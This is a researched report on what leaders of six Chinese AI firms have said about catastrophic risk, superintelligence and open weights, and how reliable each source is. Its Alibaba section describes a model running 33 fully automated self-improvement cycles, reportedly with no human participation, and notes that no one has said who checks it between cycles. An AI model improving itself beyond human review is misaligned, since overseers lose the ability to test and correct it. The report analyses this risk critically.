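# What Chinese AI company leaders say about safety and international cooperation

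## Who are these company leaders, and what counts as their position?

Baidu, Alibaba, Zhipu, DeepSeek, MiniMax and 01.AI are six of China's best-known artificial intelligence companies. All six have built large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, and people around the world use them, partly because many are free to download. The heads of these companies decide how much testing a model gets and who gets access to it, as their counterparts at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do. The Chinese leaders have seldom published long statements about what they think could go wrong, so the record of their views consists of speeches, interviews, letters to staff, signatures on voluntary pledges and one leaked transcript, most of it in Chinese.

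Frontier AI means general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far, so a model that counted as frontier two years ago may not count today. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on a very large scale. This could happen through misuse, for example if someone used a model to help make a biological weapon, or through loss of control, where AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. Job losses, invented facts and offensive answers are real problems, but they are not catastrophic risks in this sense, and an executive who talks only about them has not addressed catastrophic risk.

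A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. A company releases open weights when it lets anyone download them. Users can then run the model on their own machines and alter it, including its safeguards, and the company cannot take it back. People loosely call this open source, although the developer usually keeps the training data to itself. A company can instead keep the weights on its own servers and sell access.

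### The six firms

Baidu and Alibaba are the large, established companies. Robin Li co-founded Baidu, the search company, in 2000. It released its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. Alibaba sells goods online and rents out computing power, and its AI models are called Qwen. Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming) is its chief executive, and Joe Tsai, the chairman, does much of its public speaking in English.

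The other four began as start-ups. Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, grew out of Tsinghua University's computer science department in 2019. Liang Wenfeng set up DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. Yan Junjie co-founded MiniMax in Shanghai in 2021. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded Microsoft's research lab in Beijing and later ran Google's business in China, started 01.AI in 2023.

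Most of the start-up ownership figures below come from *Built and Owned* (2026) by the data company WireScreen, which traced share registers for it in August 2026. Its percentages for DeepSeek cover the Chinese operating company, and those for MiniMax cover the whole listed group. Most of its percentages for Zhipu come from Zhipu's listing prospectus.

| Firm | Who speaks for it | Ownership and listing | Open weights? |
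|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Robin Li, co-founder, chairman and chief executive | Nasdaq and Hong Kong; Li's shares carry extra votes | Some, including the Ernie 4.5 family (2025) |
| Alibaba | Eddie Wu, chief executive; Joe Tsai, chairman | New York and Hong Kong; a partnership of senior managers nominates most of the board | Many Qwen models, but not every top version |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Zhang Peng, chief executive; Tang Jie, co-founder and chief scientist | Hong Kong since January 2026; eight shareholders acting together hold 30.2%, government bodies 4.9%, Tsinghua 3.5% | Yes, the GLM series |
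| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, founder and chief executive | Private; Liang holds 81.6%, a national AI fund 0.28% | Yes, its main models |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie, co-founder, chairman and chief executive | Hong Kong since January 2026; Yan had 72.1% of votes at listing, Alibaba holds 12.6% of shares | Yes, text models such as M1 and M2 (2025) |
| 01.AI | Kai-Fu Lee, founder and chief executive | Private; new money from Hangzhou state investors; aims to list in Hong Kong in 2027 | Formerly, the Yi series; it now adapts other firms' models |

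The last column describes what each firm usually does, which could change with its next model. Alibaba's newest flagship is Qwen4-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters according to 证券时报's *股价巨震，阿里业绩出炉，AI、算力业务爆发* (2026), a Securities Times report on the company's November results. Alibaba did not release the weights of two earlier Max models, Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max. Zhipu launched GLM-5.4 the same month through a subscription to its coding service, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026), but it may still offer the model for download later.

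Tang and Zhang both speak for Zhipu, but of the two, only Zhang can commit the company. 财新网's *智谱三杰* (2026), a Caixin profile of the firm's leading trio, names Tang as chief scientist, Zhang as chief executive and Liu Debing as chairman. Liu and Zhang sit on the board. Tang is not among the nine directors listed in 智谱's *于2026年11月13日举行之临时股东会投票表决结果* (2026), a notice to the stock exchange after a shareholders' meeting. He is the better-known scientist, though, and has a founder's influence inside the firm.

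01.AI no longer trains frontier models. In January 2025 it announced that most of its infrastructure and pretraining staff would join Alibaba, according to *零一万物三周年内部讲话* (2026), a report by the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) on a speech Lee gave to employees. (Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of text.) In September 2026 the firm's public platform stopped offering model trials and paid access. Lee now says the company customises DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM for corporate clients and earns about half its revenue outside China, according to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment worth hundreds of millions* (2026). Chang (2026), in *01.AI targets Hong Kong IPO in 2027 with enterprise AI pivot*, also reports that the company sells decision-making tools to businesses instead of developing frontier models. Lee was therefore competing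 with other frontier developers when he made his remarks in 2023 and 2024, but has since become a customer of those still building such models.

Because of these ties, if all six leaders praise open weights, that should count as considerably fewer than six independent opinions. Alibaba is the largest outside shareholder in MiniMax, has backed Zhipu and took on much of 01.AI's research staff. 01.AI builds on models from three of the other five companies.

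US restrictions also target half of the group's companies. The US government put Zhipu under export controls in January 2025, and in June 2026, WireScreen notes, the Defense Department added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies. When the heads of these three firms talk about cooperation with Americans, they do so as leaders of companies that the US government has already singled out.

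### One word for safety and security

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". Food safety is food *anquan*, and national security is national *anquan*. The surrounding words usually make the meaning clear, but in discussions of AI they often don't.

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean either "safety" or "security". Xi Jinping used it twice in one sentence when he spoke to the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, on 31 October 2018. According to Xinhua, the state news agency, he called for officials to guard against AI's potential risks, to protect the people's interests and national *anquan*, and to 确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控. A translator could render that last clause equally faithfully as "ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable" or "ensure that AI is secure, reliable and controllable". The choice affects whether he seems worried about accidents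 or about hackers, foreign suppliers and political trouble. The word "controllable" doesn't settle which meaning he intended, because Chinese officials also use it for technology that does not depend on foreign firms.

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security". English translators have to pick one, and their choice can make a speaker sound closer to Western safety researchers than he is, or further away. A company head who promises *anquan* may be promising censorship filters, protection against data theft or tests for dangerous capabilities, and readers can tell which only from the rest of the passage. If he goes on to talk about systems that escape human control, for which Chinese has the much less ambiguous word *shikong* (失控), he means safety in the sense that matters for catastrophic risk.

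### Which evidence carries most weight

A signed document is the strongest evidence of a company's position, because its wording is fixed and other people can check the company's later conduct against it. Stock exchange filings are also useful for Baidu, Alibaba, Zhipu and MiniMax, since false statements in them carry legal liability. But someone else has often drafted the text a company signs, and a voluntary pledge may carry no penalty for breaking it. A company may also sign because its rivals did or because a ministry would notice a refusal. In a prospectus, lawyers write the risk section to cover as many hazards as they can, so it is poor evidence of what the chief executive privately worries about.

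The next kind of source is a speech under the leader's own name, which has a date, a setting, an audience and often a video. At the World Governments Summit in Dubai in February 2025, Robin Li shared the stage with the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates, a country spending heavily on the technology. *Baidu CEO defends heavy AI investments as competition heats up* (Lim, 2025) reports Li's message that companies "just cannot stop investing", which is good evidence of what he wanted foreign governments and investors to hear. At a party-sponsored forum in China, Li would have reason to echo official language. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, which both ministers and foreign reporters attend, he would have reason to echo official language and appeal to foreign listeners. A statement deserves more trust if a leader repeats it to both domestic and foreign audiences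 than if only one of them hears it.

Most readers see only the parts of a speech that a news outlet chose to report. Chinese state media choose the lines that suit current policy, so a safety warning may be left out, or a passing one may become the headline. Local official outlets have their own interests too. After Hangzhou's state investors put money into 01.AI in October 2026, *李开复的AI新战场，为何是杭州？* (张, 2026), published on a city news site, presented the firm as another heavyweight headquarters for general-purpose models, alongside DeepSeek and Qwen. The article explains further down that Lee had stopped competing in that field, so anyone who read only the opening would misunderstand what the city had invested in. A full text or recording is therefore better evidence of a leader's position than any summary.

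Interviews allow follow-up questions, and leaders may depart from their prepared answers. But editors cut interviews, and people tidy up their own motives in hindsight. Kai-Fu Lee told 宋 (2026), in *对话李开复*, that he gave up foundation models after calculating how much money it would take to come first and how likely that was. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure*, he conceded the race after DeepSeek. Either account fits the dates. Lee's company, 01.AI, announced the transfer of its staff on 2 January 2025, about a week after DeepSeek released its strong V3 model and 18 days before it released R1, the model that made it famous. Lee's version may well be accurate, but he gave it while preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave him a reason to present the retreat as foresight.

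Letters and talks to employees belong near interviews as evidence of a leader's position. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) covers a letter in which Tang Jie told staff about a new push towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI roughly at human level across most tasks. Leaders can be franker in such a letter than in a speech. But the founder of a listed company knows that a message to all staff will probably reach the press, and Huxiu's exclusive report on Lee's anniversary talk included order figures and a listing target that would have appealed to investors.

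A subordinate's remark is weaker evidence of the leader's view than the leader's own words, even when the subordinate knows more about the subject. Remarks by a chief technology officer or a researcher on a conference panel can show what people inside the firm discuss and what the firm will tolerate in public, but the chief executive may disagree or may never have thought about the subject. It is most tempting to treat such remarks as the leader's view at DeepSeek, whose founder rarely appears in public.

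An unconfirmed transcript ranks lower still. In July 2026 what seemed to be Liang's remarks at a closed meeting with investors spread across Chinese social media, but DeepSeek did not confirm that they were authentic, as Feng (2026) reported in the *South China Morning Post*. The version in 腾讯科技's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切* comes from the technology news service of Tencent, which had just invested in DeepSeek. Its editors sorted 118 remarks by theme and lightly reworked them, so a reader often cannot tell what question Liang was answering. Some of the text is garbled. One remark gives the firm's lag behind the United States as 12 months, then 12 to 18, then 6 to 12, then two years. Another refers to "not open-sourcing" where Liang seems to have meant the opposite. The transcript is still valuable, because a founder may be more candid with investors in private than on a stage. It can support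 claims about the general direction of Liang's thinking, provided the doubt is stated each time, but not arguments that depend on a single phrase.

This order reflects how firmly each statement can be attributed to the speaker, not how sincere it is. A pledge that a company's lawyers approved may reveal less about its founder's beliefs than an unguarded answer in a leak.

A leader's silence about loss of control is weak evidence of his position. He may think the danger is remote, he may worry about it but consider the topic politically awkward, or no one may have asked him. His silence is informative only if he had an obvious occasion to speak, such as a direct question he avoided or a pledge his competitors signed and he did not. Wu's comments on Alibaba's quarterly results covered shopping and demand for AI, as such comments normally do, so the absence of catastrophic risk from them reveals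 nothing about his views. There is even less evidence about Liang, who says very little in public about anything.

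## What have the heads of Baidu, Alibaba and 01.AI said about catastrophic risk?

Robin Li of Baidu, Eddie Wu of Alibaba and Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI often talk about AI but rarely mention catastrophic risk. Li doubts that the all-purpose system other people worry about will ever exist. Wu expects it to exist, wants Alibaba to help build it, and says he is optimistic. Lee has written at length about the dangers of AI, including autonomous weapons, but mostly before he ran a company that trained large models.

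### Robin Li of Baidu

Li has been close to the people who write China's AI rules. In July 2023 Baidu became a leader of the task force on large language models in the government's AI standards group. Li told TIME that year that the group's mood had shifted towards building more than regulating. At an industry event in Shenzhen in November 2023, he warned that constantly redeveloping foundation models (the large general models on which other companies build products) was "an enormous waste of social resources" (Confino, 2023). Baidu already had such a model on the market, so any rival that took his advice would have been a potential customer.

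In May 2024, at the VivaTech fair in Paris, Li said AGI was more than ten years away and that he feared AI was improving too slowly. At the Dubai summit in February 2025, he said that "innovation can't be planned" (Fortune, 2025) and that people can only foster an environment where it happens. He has also argued that halting innovation would be a greater danger to humanity than the uncertainty innovation brings.

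That last argument is the nearest Li comes to weighing catastrophic risk, but he ranks two dangers without saying how likely or how bad he thinks either one is. Hardly anyone who worries about loss of control wants to halt innovation in general. The best-known proposal, an open letter of March 2023, was for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and someone who accepted Li's ranking could still have signed it.

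Robin Li gave his fullest answers in an interview at Baidu World, the company's conference in Beijing, in November 2025. TIME published a condensed and edited version the following January as *Baidu’s Robin Li on China’s Push to Diffuse AI Throughout Society* (Campbell, 2026). Campbell, not Li, brought up the "Manhattan Project", the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. He told Li that US policymakers talked about that kind of push for AGI, while China's policy was to spread AI through society, and asked whether it helped for Americans to talk of an arms race.

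Li agreed that the two countries had "very different views". He said mainstream Americans treat AI like a Manhattan Project and see AGI as the way to get ahead of China and everyone else. "We care more about applications," he said, giving the example of Chinese factories that have to make goods cheaply and efficiently. He did not say whether he thought the American approach was dangerous.

In the printed interview, Li says of the American effort that "the state invests hugely", but in the video on Dailymotion he says "they invest hugely", referring to the mainstream Americans he mentioned in the previous sentence. The spoken version could just as easily refer to OpenAI and Google as to a government programme. The print edition also has Baidu helping cities set up data-labelling centres that hire thousands of people, while the figure in the recording is hundreds.

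Campbell later said that the American push for safeguards seemed to have disappeared. He asked whether Li found that reckless and whether the United States should regulate as China had. "I would be very careful about that," Li replied. He wanted guardrails, but he thought regulators could hardly expect to understand the models better than their developers do. He said they should stay "a half step back", watch how the technology evolves and then write the rules, because rules that came first would be "a speed bump for innovation".

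Li also recalled that in early 2023 people called for a six-month delay to make sure AI was safe. In China, he said, "nothing really happened", although regulations there do guide the development of new technology. This is the only time in the interview that Li speaks of AI as very dangerous, and he was describing what Americans thought.

#### Does a focus on applications make catastrophe unlikely?

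It is natural to infer from Li's other views that he thinks catastrophic risk is low, though he never says so in the interview. By AGI he means a single model that is better than anyone at everything, and he is "not even convinced" that there is such a thing. Baidu trains its Ernie models for particular uses, such as search and "digital humans", the computer-generated presenters that sell goods on live streams. Li argues that even someone as smart as Einstein will struggle to solve a problem he doesn't know exists, so useful AI has to be fitted to a place and a task. If AI takes the form of many such specialized tools, no single system would be powerful enough to escape human control. Mistakes would happen locally, in one taxi or on one production line, and a regulator half a step behind could correct them.

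Li is partly right. A tool that does one job in one setting is easier to test and switch off than a general agent, and a rule written too early may address the wrong hazard.

Li's doubts about AGI, even if correct, don't reduce the danger of misuse, which doesn't require AGI in his sense. Someone who wants to make a pathogen or break into a power grid needs a model that is good enough at biology or hacking, whether or not it excels at anything else.

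Ernie is a general-purpose model that Baidu strengthens in the areas its products need, and some of those areas are sensitive. Li told Campbell that digital humans need sales scripts that are "really convincing", so that people are willing to pay. Swindlers and propagandists would also want a model that is good at persuading strangers.

Li's preference for applications concerns what Baidu should build and doesn't address how much danger there is from AI built elsewhere. He said he thought the American pursuit of cutting-edge technology was "good, too", because it helps humanity explore the ultimate possibilities, and that he was following it closely. If an American lab lost control of a system, Baidu's focus on applications would not protect anyone in Beijing.

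His forecasting record should also make him less comfortable with waiting. Asked how AI would change society in ten years, he said there was "huge uncertainty", and that a year earlier he could not have imagined how powerful the technology would look. That uncertainty is a good reason not to set AGI aside or rely on regulators who move second. Moving second works when harms start small and happen often, as with minor car crashes, but it works badly when the first serious failure may be the catastrophe.

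Baidu's robotaxis are a counterexample to the speed-bump argument. Li said that a self-driving car may not go on the road in China until a regulation allows it, whereas states such as Texas had no robotaxi regulation. Baidu's service had still reached about 22 cities, so requiring permission in advance is evidently compatible with quick progress, at least when the government wants the product.

Li's argument suits Baidu's business interests. He told Campbell that Baidu probably could not match what Google and OpenAI invest in training models, and a company in that position has a strong reason to think that the race to AGI does not matter. Li may also believe his own argument, since he has been telling people to focus on applications since 2023, when Baidu was still ahead of most of its Chinese rivals.

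Unemployment was the harm he discussed most concretely with Campbell. He expects pressure on jobs in the near term and many new jobs later. He doesn't discuss biological or cyber weapons in any of these remarks, or say what Baidu would do if a new Ernie model turned out to have a dangerous capability. He says there should be guardrails but doesn't name one. He has not explained what should happen if he is wrong about AGI.

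### Eddie Wu and Joe Tsai of Alibaba

Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, said in 2017 that the first two technological revolutions had led to world wars and that the new one might lead to a third. In 2019, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, he told Elon Musk that machines could not come to control people, because people had invented the machines. Musk disagreed, and Ma's reason was a poor one, since people have failed to control many of their inventions. Ma stepped down as chairman the month after the conference, and his successors have not discussed loss of control. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying in April 2025 that technology "isn't just about conquering the stars and the oceans" and should preserve "the spark" in people. He no longer speaks for the company, so these remarks shed little light on Alibaba's present position.

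Joe Tsai, Alibaba's current chairman, has talked about risk mainly in terms of investors losing money. In March 2025, at a bank's summit in Hong Kong, he said he saw the beginnings of a bubble in data-centre construction, with companies putting up buildings before they had customers. By June 2026 he had no such doubts about Alibaba's own spending. *‘We’re all in’* (Ye, 2026) reports that his message to VivaTech that year was to invest in every part of the AI business and find out later which parts win. Neither talk is evidence of what he thinks about AI systems that escape human control.

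#### Wu's three stages to superintelligence

Eddie Wu has gone much further than Tsai in his predictions about AI. On 24 September 2025 he opened Alibaba Cloud's annual Apsara conference in Hangzhou with a speech called "The Path Toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence, or AI well beyond human level). ChinaTalk (2025) called the speech the first time a major Chinese tech company had "seriously evangelized" superintelligence, after years of Chinese executives talking about AI cautiously and as a practical tool.

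Wu said that AGI now appeared inevitable and would be only a beginning. He said it would free people from 80% of routine work, and that ASI would then produce "super scientists" who might solve problems in medicine, energy and climate, and even make interstellar travel possible. In the English transcript in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025), he describes three stages on the way to ASI.

| Stage | What the AI does | What people do | When |
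|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence of intelligence | Learns from humanity's written knowledge; converses and reasons | Supply the knowledge | Recent years |
| Autonomous action | Breaks down complex tasks, uses and makes tools, acts in the digital and physical worlds | Set the goals | Now (September 2025) |
| Self-iteration | Learns from raw data about the physical world, builds its own training infrastructure, upgrades its own design | Wu gives them no task | No date |

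The third column would raise questions for safety researchers. Wu says that in the second stage AI acts on goals that humans have defined. He doesn't repeat this for the third, in which "every feedback loop will adjust parameters" and models correct and improve themselves until they surpass human ability. Developers can now examine a finished model before customers get it. If the parameters change with every interaction, the model in use will soon differ from the one they tested.

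Wu himself raised the central question near the end, asking how people will coexist with an intelligence beyond their own. "We are optimistic about the future," he answered. He described programmers who give one instruction in the evening and find a working system in the morning, and a future in which each person has the equivalent of 100 AI chips working for them. He compared ASI to electricity, which multiplied human physical power. These examples all assume that the superintelligence will follow instructions, but people who fear loss of control are unsure that it will.

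Wu does not mention safety testing, misuse or human oversight anywhere in the full text. The only related problem he raises is privacy, in a passage about the drawbacks of accessing models over the internet. He chose superintelligence as his subject and asked the audience how humans would live with it, so his silence on what could go wrong is more informative than most in this field, even though a cloud company's customer event is not an obvious place to discuss catastrophe.

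Wu also made a sales argument in the speech. He said that a world on its way to ASI needs enormous computing power, and that only five or six "super AI clouds" might survive worldwide to provide it. He restated Alibaba's plan to spend 380 billion yuan on AI infrastructure over three years and expected its data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022. Alibaba's investment gives Wu a commercial reason to predict superintelligence, though it doesn't show that the prediction is insincere.

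He repeated the staged path in November 2025 at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, where he listed the stages as intelligent emergence, AGI and ASI (zhangxinyue, 2025). Many more officials were in that audience, so the Apsara speech is harder to dismiss as showmanship for customers.

One of Wu's subordinates did name a danger. Zhou Jingren, Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer, said on the state broadcaster CCTV in January 2026 that there was "a real risk" that the most advanced technology would end up with a handful of tech giants, because so few can afford the computing power. Geopolitechs' *A CCTV conversation* has the transcript. Zhou gave this as a reason to release models openly. His concern is in tension with Wu's forecast of five or six dominant clouds, one of which Alibaba intends to run. Concentration of power is a serious worry, but it concerns who owns AI, and an openly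 shared system can still be misused or behave in ways its users can't stop.

#### The September 2026 conference

A year after the ASI speech, Wu spoke about thinking as a commodity at the Apsara conference on 22 September 2026. He said that machines now do less than 3% as much thinking as humans, but that in future they would do more than 1,000 times as much. Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026) reports his conclusion that machines would eventually handle 99.9% of cognitive work, which is the same claim expressed as a share (1,000 parts out of 1,001). He said machines already do 99.9% of physical work. He also said every field could have millions of AI experts, and he closed by saying, "The more powerful AI becomes, the more powerful humans become."

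Wu presented this forecast as good news for people, who would have more time and creative space. But if machines do 99.9% of the thinking, they will also do nearly all of the thinking involved in checking machines. Wu's comparison between physical and mental work overlooks the fact that people still decide where engines go, even though engines do most of the world's physical work.

The announcement most directly relevant to catastrophic risk was about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps make a better version of itself, which then helps make the next one. Researchers worry about losing control of this process because each round may leave people with less understanding of the result and less time to react. According to Alibaba's press release, carried by LiveNews.co.nz as *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026), Qwen3.8-Max went through 33 cycles in more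 than a month of fully automated runs.

According to 锌产业's *吴泳铭的机器智能预言和阿里的云栖时刻* (2026), a trade commentary, the model began each cycle by looking for its weaknesses in internal test logs and user feedback. It then built a process for generating training data, designed experiments and diagnosed errors. It tested the new data on a small model first, and only the data that helped went into training the large one. The update raised Qwen3.8-Max's score from 40 to 45 on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, although some of the gain came from other training methods. In a separate experiment, the model worked on the design of a chip component for over 60 hours and made it 42% smaller with no loss of performance.

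As described, the model improved the data it learned from but did not redesign itself from scratch, so this was a limited version of Wu's third stage. He had described that stage as the future one year earlier. Alibaba also said that Qwen 4 was in training and that Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5 would have 5 to 10 trillion parameters, compared with 2.4 trillion for Qwen3.8-Max.

It is unclear how much of this Wu said himself. *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事* (李, 2026) includes self-improvement in an account of Wu's thinking, as the specific path to superintelligence, and adds that humans took "zero" part in the cycles. 锌产业 credits the technical claims to Liu Dayiheng (刘大一恒), who leads the Qwen language model project. The press release doesn't attribute them to anyone. The safest reading is that self-improvement is company policy, announced at an event where Wu gave the opening speech, and that the details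 came from Liu. The phrase about zero participation may be 李's own.

The accounts also differ on who said what in the one remark from the event that sounds like AI safety. According to 李, Wu said that a clever enough brain was not sufficient and that AI should also align (对齐) with human culture, aesthetics and values. 锌产业 attributes the point about the brain to Liu. Researchers use "align" to mean making AI systems pursue what people intend, but this passage is about models that understand voices, images and facial expressions, so its meaning is closer to good taste than to control.

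*Anquan* did come up in Hangzhou, in the sense of security. Alibaba Cloud's technology chief, Li Feifei (李飞飞), listed security, control, trust and identity checks among the things companies need before they can use AI agents widely. With such measures, a business can decide what an agent may open and can record what it did. They would also help in a loss-of-control incident, unless the agent had got around them. But Alibaba was selling them as features for customers, and the published accounts don't connect them with the 33 cycles in its own labs.

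Wu had an obvious occasion to say more. ABC News' *China's Alibaba unveils new powerful chip and ambitious AI model plans* (2026), an Associated Press story, noted that he spoke while American AI leaders were calling for an overall slowdown and the day before Xi Jinping was due in Washington for talks that would cover AI. Yicai Global's account of the keynote contains no reply to the slowdown call, though this is weaker evidence than the full transcript of 2025. In the press release, Tsai said that AI should move from technological breakthroughs "toward value creation".

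Wu has not said who checks a self-improving model between cycles, or what result would make Alibaba stop. He has predicted superintelligence in more detail than any other executive in this section, but has said nothing in these speeches about how people would keep control of it. Tsai has not discussed misuse or loss of control in the remarks described here.

### Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI

Lee has written the most about AI risk of the three, mostly before he founded 01.AI. He discusses job loss, misuse and loss of control, and has held very different views on each.

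Lee has talked mainly about job loss. In 2017 he predicted that AI would replace half of all jobs within ten years, and in 2024 he said the forecast was proving accurate. His book *AI Superpowers* (2018) argued that within 10 to 20 years AI would be technically able to automate 40 to 50% of jobs in the United States. Lee called this the real AI crisis, and feared that it would increase inequality and take away people's sense of purpose. He proposed that governments pay people for care work, community service and education. Job loss is not in itself a catastrophic risk, though, and Lee's remedy was a social policy that did not involve making AI systems safer.

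Lee has been frankest about misuse. *AI 2041* (2021), which he wrote with the novelist Chen Qiufan, combines short stories with Lee's commentary on the technology. In one story, a scientist bent on revenge sends out swarms of killer drones. In his commentary, Lee treats autonomous weapons, which find and kill people without a human decision, as the gravest danger in the book. In an essay for *The Atlantic* the same year, he called them the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms. He worried that terrorists could afford them and that a state could use them without risking its own soldiers. He considered remedies, including a ban and a requirement that a human approve each strike, and found difficulties with all of them. Lee published both works before he founded 01.AI. Neither Li nor Wu has made as clear a statement about catastrophic risk in the speeches and interviews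 above.

Lee was much less worried about loss of control. *AI Superpowers* presents superintelligence as a distant prospect that would need several fundamental scientific breakthroughs, and Lee thought the argument between utopians and doomsayers distracted people from unemployment. In *AI 2041* he still did not expect AGI within twenty years. He did not show that a superintelligent system would be safe. His confidence depended on such a system being far off, so his view needs revisiting if AI advances faster than he expected.

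The technology then advanced very fast. In 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, Lee founded 01.AI, whose mission statement said it wanted to make AGI accessible and beneficial to everyone. He had previously said AGI was more than twenty years away. He may have changed his mind about the timing, or the wording may have been what an AI start-up had to tell investors in 2023. Either way, the argument in his books for not worrying about loss of control had lost its main support, and he did not replace it in anything as careful as those books.

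Lee's more recent talks have been about practical uses of AI. On 4 February 2026 he appeared on a Spring Festival programme of China's state media group with Jiang Changjian, deputy director of a research centre on AI governance. The Global AI Innovation Governance Center's *Jiang Changjian in Conversation with Kai-Fu Lee* (2026) reproduces the conversation from Lee's WeChat account. Its title describes 2026 as the first year of multi-agent deployment, meaning that several AI agents divide up a job, and the topics included the AI skills that young people should learn. Because the text passed through Lee's account, it is better evidence of what he was content to publish than of everything he and Jiang discussed.

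Lee's company now sells businesses decision-making tools in which agents work together without a person approving each step. Such agents are closer to the loss-of-control problem than anything Lee was writing about in 2018. He has not said whether he still believes what he wrote in 2021 about how far away AGI is. He also has not explained how his warning about cheap, widely available weapons applies to AI models that are also cheap and widely available, or who is responsible for the safeguards when 01.AI adapts a model that another company trained.

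## What have the founders of Zhipu, DeepSeek and MiniMax said about catastrophic risk?

Zhang Peng of Zhipu has taken a stronger public position on catastrophic risk than Robin Li or Eddie Wu. In October 2025, he signed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe, according to the campaign group behind the call. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek wants AI to develop its own successors, and in the leaked transcript of his long talk with investors, he mentions no danger in that. Yan Junjie of MiniMax discussed who will own powerful AI in a prominent conference speech.

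### Zhang Peng and Tang Jie of Zhipu

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, organised the call that Zhang signed and also grades AI companies on safety. In summer 2025 it wrote that Zhipu rarely discussed extreme risks. It added that Zhang and Tang Jie, the chief scientist, had acknowledged a need to prepare for existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival, and to align superintelligent systems. Later that year it found that Zhipu did not discuss the potential for extreme risks in its corporate communications, although the firm's leaders had begun to engage more with the subject.

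The institute doesn't quote Tang or give a date for his remarks. Its summary is decent evidence that he has raised the subject, but it doesn't include how likely he thinks a disaster is or how he would prevent one. Tang has also signed a statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), unofficial meetings of Chinese and Western scientists.

The statement Zhang signed calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the work. More than 65,000 people had signed by the time the Future of Life Institute published its newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. Signing alongside so many others carries little personal risk, and people sign as individuals, so Zhang's signature does not bind Zhipu.

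The head of Zhipu is still a surprising name to find on the call for a prohibition. The institute's entries on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind list the heads of all three as signing a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction from AI, but don't list any of them as signing the call. The 2023 statement asked the world to treat that risk as a priority, which a company can do without limiting what it builds. On paper, the head of Zhipu has asked for more than his best-known American and British counterparts.

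Weeks earlier, Zhang had sounded much less worried. On 30 September 2025, as Zhipu released its GLM-4.6 model, he said that superintelligence might arrive by 2030 but would probably surpass humans only in some respects. Reuters' *Partial superintelligence by 2030* (2025) reports that he thought the concept too vague for a specific timeline. "People reach different conclusions when discussing this issue," he said in The Standard's version of the story, *China's Zhipu AI says full artificial superintelligence unlikely by 2030*.

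The two views are compatible but awkward to combine, because a ban must define what it forbids and Zhang had just said that the definition was unclear. A system that is better than any human at AI research or at breaking into computers, but worse at most other things, would be a partial superintelligence by Zhang's September description. The most important practical question is whether the ban should cover such a system, because it could do great damage or help to build a more complete superintelligence. A chief executive who expects nothing beyond partial superintelligence by 2030 also gives up little in the near term by supporting a ban on the full kind.

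Zhipu has meanwhile kept working towards AGI. In a letter to staff in January 2026, Tang named continual learning and the "autonomous evolution" of models among his research aims. In an interview with the founder of the investment site Xueqiu, Zhang described progress as limited by a series of changing bottlenecks. He said people first thought that better algorithms would lead straight to AGI, then began to worry that the internet held too little usable data (Geopolitechs, *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*).

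Zhipu as a company signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, more than a year before the institute described its communications, which qualifies the institute's finding of corporate silence. In these commitments, AI developers voluntarily promised to set thresholds for severe risks and publish safety frameworks. Even so, customers and new employees learn about a company from its own announcements, and few of them will look up what its chief executive has signed.

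### Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek

Liang is so private, Feng notes, that only a couple of photographs of him circulate online. In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese business outlet 暗涌, he said AGI might be two, five or ten years away, but would come within our lifetimes. He did not choose to publish the next long account of his thinking.

#### How the transcript came out

Liang spoke to investors online for about four hours while DeepSeek was raising money from outsiders for the first time. The file that later circulated dates the meeting to 20 May 2026. The host warned the investors that Liang had shared sensitive information and asked them not to record the screen or pass on figures such as the number of chips.

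The Chinese outlet "elsewhere" (别处发生) reported on the meeting in June. On the evening of 22 July it published *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), which contains 52 remarks collected from several people, and warned that some of the wording might differ from the original. The next morning the business site Huxiu published *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”* (2026), a text based on a PDF circulating in WeChat groups.

Huxiu warned that names, numbers and phrases in this text could be wrong. Software had transcribed the speech and AI had then tidied the transcript, without separating the speakers. Huxiu had no recording to check it against, and neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed any of it.

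The longest version is a PDF on the finance site Gelonghui (格隆汇). It does label the speakers, but someone seems to have added the labels afterwards, since Liang's name often appears twice at the start of an answer. One investor addresses Liang as "Brother Yang". The PDF has asterisks in place of one competitor's name, which Huxiu's text gives as Zhipu.

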